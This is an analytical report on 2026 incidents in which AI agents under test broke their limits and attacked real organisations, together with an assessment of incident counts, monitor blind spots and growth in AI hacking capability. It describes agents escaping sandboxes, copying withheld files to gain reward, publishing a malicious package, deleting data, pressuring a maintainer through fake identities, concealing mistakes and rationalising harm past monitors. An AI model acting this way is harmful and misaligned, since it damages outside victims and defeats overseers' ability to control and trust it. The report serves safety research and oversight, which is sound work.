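OpenAI traced this behaviour partly to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see. It gained access to where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed past reasoning and found that this general kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. During the test, agents were more likely to join the board and the attack if they had harder tasks or did more reasoning.

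### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases among 141,006 runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how each one started. The agents had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but put no limits on where they could look. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

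Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The model's reasoning eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, but the model never stopped for that reason. Anthropic later reported that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If those records were valuable, this case would count as serious damage (tier 3).

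Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, hoping its fictional target would install it. To open an account, it spent hundreds of steps trying to get an email address and a phone number, and looked for money to pay for the number. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems, which Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

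The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

By 30 July, Anthropic had spoken to two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third.

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. One of them, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the agent gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed settings and read personal information. It had tried to abandon the task after finding that it couldn't reach its intended target. Anthropic then ran a broader automated scan of about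 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe as these four.

The September assessment also revised Anthropic's explanation of the first three cases. In July, the company had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote.

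The change is based mainly on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test about 45% of the time with or without them. The model gave up that route only when it was explicitly told that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet.

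Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The open connection explains how the agents could reach real companies, but the replays suggest that Mythos 5 would have continued despite strong hints that it was doing real harm. The internal research model also looks less careful than it did in July, because it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays of its run. Its original decision to stop may have been luck.

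Anthropic investigated itself and used AI models to grade much of the evidence. Its revised conclusion is less flattering to the company than the original, which is some reason to take it seriously. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases independently.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

AISI began its tests on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also didn't explicitly tell them what they must not do online.

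In 10 of 122 runs, an agent given a cybersecurity challenge to solve took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Cyber Daily's report on AISI's statement of 4 August. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

The most unusual actions targeted an open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Agents tried to insert malicious code and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). If the maintainer had given in, the code could have reached everyone who installed the next version. In the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, the agents mostly attacked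 machines, but here they tried to manipulate a person who did not know a test was under way.

The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute still said the behaviour showed signs of possible deception and was more severe than it had anticipated. The case does not fit neatly into the severity tiers. No agent broke into an outsider's system, but the incident was not fully contained, because the agents acted under false names in public and took up a stranger's time.

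AISI detected the activity faster than the two companies had detected theirs. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and began investigating within an hour, and the institute ended the tests. By then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days.

### Common features and differences

The known incidents are concentrated in cyber tests partly because people looked there. Anthropic first searched only its cyber tests, and organisations have more reason to check an agent they have told to attack something. Anthropic's later scan covered many other kinds of work and found nothing comparable, so the pattern is probably real at that company. It is less clear at OpenAI, where an agent left the first note for others during a training task that depended on a file of protein data.

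Long runs were also typical. Each run in Anthropic's cases involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and many of OpenAI's agents ran for several days. Both companies found that misbehaviour can build up during a run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

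Companies discovered most of the incidents late. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the Opus 4.6 case. OpenAI also took 54 days to notice that one of its agents had gotten into an Australian statistics portal, one of the incidents in Bouke's audit. Hugging Face's detection of its attacker set off the chain of searches, and without it Anthropic might not have found its cases in July. Other developers may have similar cases in records that nobody has read, so the public record is best treated as a minimum.

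The cases differ most clearly in how the agents got online. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they broke out. Anthropic's agents used a connection that was open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its agents access. Checking the network settings before the tests would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents exploited flaws that the software's developer did not know about.

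This difference also affects how to measure exposure. At Anthropic and AISI, the number of runs that could reach real systems depended on people's decisions and mistakes. At OpenAI, the agents increased that number themselves by gaining access to the whole internet in runs that were supposed to be sealed off. A count based on the access developers intended to give would have put the exposure of those runs at zero.

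## Do the recorded counts show that incidents are becoming more frequent?

A few detailed cases cannot establish a trend, so the natural place to look for one is the databases that count AI incidents over time. One of the broadest, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, shows rapid growth. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in China, gives these totals from the monitor:

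| Period | Records | Average per month | Growth in monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2,700 | 225 | |
| 2025 | about 4,600 | 383 | × 1.7 |
| January–August 2026 | more than 4,600 | 575 | × 1.5 |

If the rest of 2026 matches the first eight months, the year will end with about 6,900 records, roughly 2.6 times the 2024 total.

These totals are weak evidence about autonomous attacks, because the monitor collects news reports of every kind of AI harm. Its records include deepfake fraud, impersonation, false content and disputes over automated decisions, as well as hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. If break-ins by AI agents had risen from none to 50 in a year, they would make up less than 1% of the annual total. Pustozerova and colleagues separately plot incidents involving language models or agents, and find that these are a large fraction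 of all recorded incidents. This narrower group is still too broad, since it can include a chatbot's harmful answer as well as an agent's intrusion.

### Narrower counts

The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number after an editor has researched it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 148 entries from May to July 2026, only 11 of them in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least five of those 11 involve an attack or deception by a person, such as an X user who reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens by writing to it in Morse code. In one entry closer to the kind of incident predicted, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop.

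At least 15 of the 148 entries are about Kosovo. Atherton had noticed AI-generated media around an election there and worked backward through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. An entry's date is also a poor guide to when the event happened. One of the new entries is about a wrongful arrest in 2021, while several agent cases from late July 2026 missed the cut-off.

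A third tracker, at MIT, uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it does not provide an independent check. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether those models classify incidents as consistently as human experts.

The count closest to the prediction comes from users' posts about their own AI tools. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts on X that contained a screenshot of, or link to, an AI conversation. It looked for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as openly acting against the user's intentions. It counted incidents whose evidence scored at least five on a nine-point scale. From more than 183,000 transcripts, it identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number was 4.9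 times higher at the end of that period than at the start.

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors also checked whether people were talking about the subject more. Posts discussing scheming increased only 1.7-fold over the same period, so incidents per post nearly tripled. This is better evidence of a real rise than the OECD's totals, but it does not show that agents became more likely to misbehave, because the number of people using agents may have grown much faster than the number of posts about scheming. The incidents were mostly far less serious than the break-ins of 2026. Some agents got around safeguards and deleted important files, but the researchers found nothing catastrophic.

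The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, uses the same definition of an incident. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye. If the two series are comparable, growth has not been steady, because steady growth from October to March would put the March figure at roughly 220, and June had only a little over 150. The July jump coincided with the first news of the Hugging Face break-in, which gave users a reason to look for misbehaviour and post about it.

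### Missing denominators and changing methods

None of these databases records how often people used AI, so they can't show whether each use is becoming more or less dangerous. According to official figures cited in the World Internet Conference report, the share of EU businesses using AI rose across industries between 2023 and 2025, and multiplied in manufacturing, retail and construction. If total use more than doubled while the OECD's records grew 1.7-fold, recorded harm per use would have fallen.

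Rates are available for a few of the 2026 tests, but they aren't comparable. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analysed 18 incidents and found that only AISI's report gave the exposure figure needed to calculate a rate. AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs. All of those actions occurred among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none occurred in the other 44 runs.

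Anthropic's July search found one case per 47,000 runs. That total includes every run searched, whether or not it could reach the internet. AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times higher, partly because AISI gave its agents open internet access and counted failed attempts as well as break-ins. The gap between the two rates mainly reflects differences in test conditions.

The OECD changed its method during the period when its records grew fastest. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models replaced older machine-learning software for classifying news reports in November 2024. The OECD then began reclassifying earlier records. Unless it had finished doing so, part of the rise from 2024 to 2025 could come from the change of software. The same page gives the monitor's average output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and around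 30 in another, which is about 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

### How news coverage creates records

Heavier coverage can add records even when nothing new has happened. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor based on news about the Observatory's July figure of more than 300 incidents. The OECD's software classified that news as a new incident, with harms that included "injury to persons via cyberattacks".

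Long-running stories can also be counted more than once. The monitor adds articles to a record for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events, although its software tries to merge similar records. The Hugging Face break-in made news in July and again in late August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports, so it could easily have produced several records.

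Journalists' interests also shift. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's records into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others decline or come and go. A growing share for cyberattacks, for instance, could reflect more attacks or just more interest in them.

Reviews of old logs also distort the apparent timing of incidents. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), noted that several separate incidents had surfaced "over the past few weeks". They surfaced together largely because one disclosure set off a search for others. A chart of the six cases in the previous section by date of disclosure would show none in the first half of 2026 and then a sudden burst, while a chart by date of event would start in January and show a more gradual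 build-up.

### Voluntary disclosure and related cases

Public knowledge of these incidents depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. Lemieux and Abouzeid group incidents into 16 rows, and in 13 of them the developer is one or both of these companies. The other rows cover an academic experiment, simulated scenarios with several companies' models, and an agent run by an unknown operator. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked for or published them. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and reports what it finds will seem to have a worse record than one that does neither.

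OpenAI warns, in a passage that Lemieux and Abouzeid quote, that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". The warning also applies to changes over time, because OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September 2026, and a later rise in its reports could come from the new policy rather than from its models.

The cases are also not fully independent. The same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and the same set-up faults recur in each, so they provide much less evidence of a general trend than four incidents with different causes would. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat incidents within an organisation as related observations, not as separate confirmations of the same finding. Cases from different organisations also overlap, since Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's and AISI's, and GPT-5.6 Sol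 in both OpenAI's and AISI's.

The count also depends on what is treated as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one break-in or as the actions of about 700 agents, and AISI's tests could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. A forecaster who switches between these units can accidentally create an apparent trend.

### How good is the evidence for each case?

Lemieux and Abouzeid grade two things separately: how confident one can be that an AI agent carried out the actions, and how confident one can be about why. Each of them coded the incidents independently before they settled their disagreements. Their grades for the 16 rows, some of which cover several incidents, are as follows:

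| Confidence | That an agent acted | About why it acted |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 rows | 1 row |
| High for some incidents, medium for others | 1 row | none |
| Medium | 1 row | 7 rows |
| Low | 1 row | 8 rows |

A case needed a controlled comparison or independent corroboration to get a high grade for its explanation. Only an economic experiment on price collusion between agents got a high grade. The Hugging Face intrusion got a medium grade because OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face disagree about the agents' purpose. Anthropic's four cases also got a medium grade, after the company revised its explanation.

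These grades suggest that a count of undirected attacks can be fairly reliable. A count of misalignment incidents also depends on why the agents acted, and confidence in that explanation is low for half the rows, so two careful people could agree on what happened in every event and still report different numbers of misalignment incidents.

In 11 of the 16 rows, the evidence comes from the developer alone or from the developer and the press. Only one row describes a publicly deployed agent, which published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had closed its proposed code change. That row has the lowest grade on both scales, because the agent's operator was anonymous at first and the main source is the maintainer's account. The best-documented incidents come from training, testing and internal use, so they are weak evidence about how often agents misbehave when working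 for ordinary customers.

Lemieux and Abouzeid note that they included only incidents that somebody had observed and disclosed, and that they had no cases in which an agent faced similar conditions and behaved well. They conclude that their data cannot show how common misbehaviour is.

### Traces found by outsiders

Evidence that developers do not control can partly check their reports. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, examined public records on urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June 2026 on which agents tried to exploit flaws in websites after failing to get data from them in the normal way. The agents were doing ordinary data retrieval, not tests of hacking skill.

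The targets were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the Australian institute, an agent tried an attack minutes after a security service blocked its download. It then fetched the same public file from a server the institute used to test its site. None of the attempted exploits succeeded. Transluce linked two of the three occasions to OpenAI's agents based on their shared targets, tactics and timing.

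Transluce found the same pattern of escalation as early as 6 March, and possible agent activity in November 2025, two months before the earliest incident disclosed by a developer. These findings make the apparent surge of summer 2026 look less sudden. They also show that agents doing routine work sometimes turned to hacking, which the companies could not have discovered by searching their cyber tests.

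The check is limited because Transluce could see only activity that left a trace on one website, and it had to infer which company's agents were responsible. Its findings show that developers' reports were incomplete, but not by how much.

### Incidents nobody has counted

Repeated news coverage inflates the databases, but the true number of incidents is still higher than the recorded one because some go undetected. The OECD says on its *AI Incidents* page that media and academic reports probably capture only a small subset of incidents. Shaffer Shane and co-authors say news-based databases favour stories that are novel, emotional or involve measurable harm, so they tend to miss technical incidents that hurt nobody.

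Developers miss cases too. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. In one of those cases, models wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and the monitor took six weeks to detect it. At 20% coverage, a behaviour that many runs share will probably be found eventually, but a single unusual run has an 80% chance of going unmonitored. OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties.

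A monitor can also miss a problem even when it has the right record. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how Mythos 5 justified attacking a real software maintainer during AISI's tests. The AISI researchers found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated. They note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in Anthropic's incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

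Some evidence of incidents may be deleted before anyone looks for it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short to recognise a security breach that develops slowly. A company that deleted its logs after six months could not have found a case like Anthropic's from January, which took about seven months to discover.

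Recorded counts misstate the growth rate when the share of incidents that is recorded changes. If developers missed half of all incidents every year, the recorded number would be too low but would grow as fast as the real one. The recorded share almost certainly rose in the summer of 2026, as companies searched old logs and improved their monitoring, so the recorded surge probably exaggerates the real one. If later models concealed their actions better, the counts would instead understate growth.

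### A step without a growth rate

The number of public cases of break-ins that no one directed did rise from almost none to several within a year. In the best-known earlier incident, in July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's database, which caused serious damage, but it did not break into an outsider's system.

The step is probably not just a result of people starting to look. The earliest case Anthropic has disclosed from its searches dates from January 2026. If such break-ins had been equally common in 2025, the company should have found some from that year, provided it still had the relevant logs and searched them. Transluce's possible traces also go back only to November 2025. Both findings fit a real increase from late 2025, but neither source covers the earlier period well enough to rule out older cases.

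One step is not enough to calculate a growth rate. Researchers would need at least two periods with the same definition of an incident, a similar effort to find cases, and a count of the runs in which an incident could have happened. The Observatory may come closest to meeting the first two conditions, but its published figures start in October 2025 and do not include the number of runs.

Even a good comparison would be difficult with so few cases. Suppose researchers searched a second period of the same length just as thoroughly, and that the six cases of 2026 were independent of one another. If the underlying rate had not changed, each case would be equally likely to fall in either period. The second period would need at least 17 cases, nearly three times as many as the first, to provide clear evidence of a rise by the usual 5% standard in statistics. The real threshold would be higher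 because several of the six cases share a cause.

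## How fast is the ability to attack computers without human help growing?

The number of recorded incidents depends on who looked and who published. Tests of hacking skill largely avoid this problem, because testers can give each new model the same tasks under the same conditions. Many of the public results come from AISI, the UK institute whose own tests went wrong in July. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's newly announced Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

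### Measuring skill in human hours

A success rate can't rise above 100%, so it stops being informative once models do well. A time horizon instead expresses skill as the length of task a model can handle. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute measures time horizons for hacking. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

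The doubling time is how long it takes for the horizon of the best available models to double. If it is 4.7 months, the horizon doubles 12 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 2.55 times a year and grows by a factor of 2^2.55, or about 5.9. A horizon of 16 minutes would then grow to about 94 minutes in a year. With a doubling time of eight months, it would grow to about 45 minutes.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
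|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | × 2.8 |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | × 5.9 |
| METR's software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | × 7.2 |
| METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | × 8 |

AISI calculated the last two rows from METR's results, also at 80% reliability. METR tests software engineering, a broader skill than hacking. The similar rates suggest that hacking skill is growing along with general programming skill, and that the fast growth isn't just a result of which tasks AISI chose. AISI also checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. With any single model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

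Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. The institute doesn't know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are too short to show which. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

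Testers need tasks that a model sometimes fails to find the task length at which it becomes unreliable. Without them, an estimated horizon is an extrapolation beyond the longest task, and adding a few harder or easier tasks could change it by many hours. Any set of timed tasks has this limit, including METR's. The doubling times in the table are therefore reasonable estimates of progress up to early 2026, but they can't show how fast the newest models are improving.

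### Attacks on whole networks

A real attacker has to succeed at many small steps in a row. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never completed the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a range focused on industrial control systems in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. A model's hacking skill can thus rise substantially between releases, which a forecaster who looks only at launch dates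 would miss.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

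Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by AISI for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI gave the models no login credentials and told them only to obtain the scrambled form of the research zone's administrator password, which would give them control of that zone's Windows machines. The models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

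GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Both models succeeded in every run, so their success rates don't show this improvement.

AISI wrote that nothing so far suggests the acceleration will ease off, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a weaker claim than a forecast that the acceleration will continue. But the institute's failed prediction shows that even specialists who test these models underestimated their progress over the next few months.

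### How much harder are real networks?

Neither simulated network had security staff or an AI system to respond to an intrusion. Zero Energy had automated protection, but The Last Ones had no defensive software, and models were not penalized there for actions that would have set off alarms. The lack of responders matters a great deal for an attack that takes 15 hours, because a security team that noticed it after two could disconnect the affected machines.

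Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. An error in the network's set-up let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic, so they didn't have to break in from outside. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

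But many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, so a model that fails there may still break into an easier target on the open internet. Help Net Security reports that Haigh considers it "perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. The incidents of 2026 support his view. An early version of Opus 4.6 got into a real organisation's system in January, although the released model never completed even The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, although it failed at Zero Energy.

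AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so its results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate should reduce misuse by customers, but it is less reassuring about undirected attacks during testing, since some or all safeguards were off in all six 2026 cases.

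Large computing budgets are a weaker reason to discount the results. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) for each attempt at The Last Ones, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost at about $85 with Opus 4.6. The time-horizon tasks had a limit of only 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable between models, which understates what recent models can do. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, more computing power or human guidance could improve them.

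### Real software and OpenAI's Critical level

Some evidence comes from real software rather than simulated networks. Irregular, the firm that built the tests in Anthropic's four cases, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found and exploited several zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers did not yet know about. Some were in widely used programs and mobile devices, and GPT-5.6 Sol had found none of these flaws. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems people are using, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious they are.

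Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates the cybersecurity risk of sufficiently capable models as High or Critical. The criteria for Critical include finding zero-days. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities, and in September it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level.

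The rating is weaker evidence than the test results. OpenAI wrote the criteria and does the grading, and a company can choose the higher level as a precaution. A two-level scale also can't measure growth, because a model that has just reached High gets the same rating as one that has almost reached Critical.

### How soon do open models catch up?

The strongest hacking models have so far been closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it privately. The developer can't monitor or withdraw those copies, or stop users from removing their safeguards. Once open models match today's best closed ones, more agents will run where only the operator or a victim could notice an incident, which would probably lower the disclosure rate.

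AISI found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on single hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. If the length of tasks the best closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, open models that lag by four to seven months can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long.

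AISI warned that this result does not show whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The first evidence came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release openly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

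Kimi K3 was further behind on average, reaching step 17, roughly where Opus 4.6 had been five months earlier, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The gap was even wider in a test using 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading models used about 20 of the flaws to run any code, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 failed to do so with any of them.

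Whether one success in ten is enough depends on the defences. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, someone who runs it 20 times against such a network has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An unreliable model can therefore be nearly as dangerous as a reliable one when nobody is monitoring the network. If the network has working alarms, the early failures would probably alert the defenders.

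Haigh expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He bases this on open models trailing frontier models by four to six months, and assumes that the lag will hold for Astra, which did something AISI had never seen before. Kimi K3's results suggest that open models may catch up with frontier models much sooner on some hacking skills than on others.

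### Skill and the number of incidents

Greater skill raises the share of attempts that succeed, but that share cannot exceed 100%, so a horizon that grows 5.9-fold in a year does not imply 5.9 times as many break-ins. If agents already succeeded in half of their unsanctioned attempts, perfect skill could only double the number of break-ins from the same attempts. The increase would be larger for well-protected targets, where agents now usually fail.

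A more skilled agent can also do more damage in each break-in, whether or not it intends harm. An agent that stops at step 16 of The Last Ones has entered some of the company's machines, but one that completes all 32 steps controls the whole network and could steal or destroy far more.

None of these tests measures how often an agent would attack without being asked, because the testers ordered the attack in all of them. A model that would never break into a system unprompted could get the same score as one that often would. To find out whether more capable agents attempt such attacks more often, researchers have to assign agents ordinary tasks that give them a chance to overstep, and count how many do.

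## Do more capable models break their limits more often?

The number of undirected attacks depends partly on the attempt rate, which is the share of exposed runs in which an agent tries something its operator did not authorise. If more capable models overstep more often, incidents will increase even without more agents in use. A lower attempt rate could offset some or all of the growth in use.

### Rates from the 2026 incidents

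Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000. A count this small could easily have been different by chance. The exact 95% Poisson interval, a standard range for counts of rare independent events, is 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents gives 4.3 per 100,000.

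The denominator is a bigger problem than luck, because only runs with a working internet connection could have led to a break-in. Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs where Claude "could have obtained internet access", but does not report how many had a live connection. That number is probably much smaller, because most of Anthropic's cyber tests are not connected to the internet and one partner built all the environments in which incidents occurred. If only one run in a thousand had been connected, the three incidents would be a rate of 2%.

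The later searches don't fix this. The fourth incident came from a set of runs that the first search had missed, and Anthropic doesn't say how large that set was. Anthropic's broad scan covered about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed some sign of internet access, such as a web address. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 2,600 times lower than the July rate, even though the number of known incidents had gone up.

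AISI's denominator is clearer, because all 122 of its runs had open internet access. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. The AISI report also makes it possible to separate the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
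|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

Mythos 5 differs clearly from the five models that stayed within bounds, but GPT-5.6 Sol's difference from them could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. In some runs, AISI had accidentally given the agent a prompt implying that no solution existed within the permitted scope. That can't fully explain the overstepping, because it also happened in some runs where agents had everything they needed. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

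AISI's 8% and Anthropic's 0.002% can't be compared directly, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a large mix of tests, while AISI also counted failed attempts and used a single very hard challenge. By Anthropic's definition, AISI found 0 break-ins in 122 runs. That is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%, including Anthropic's figure, so the two results may not conflict.

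### Eight models, one simulated test

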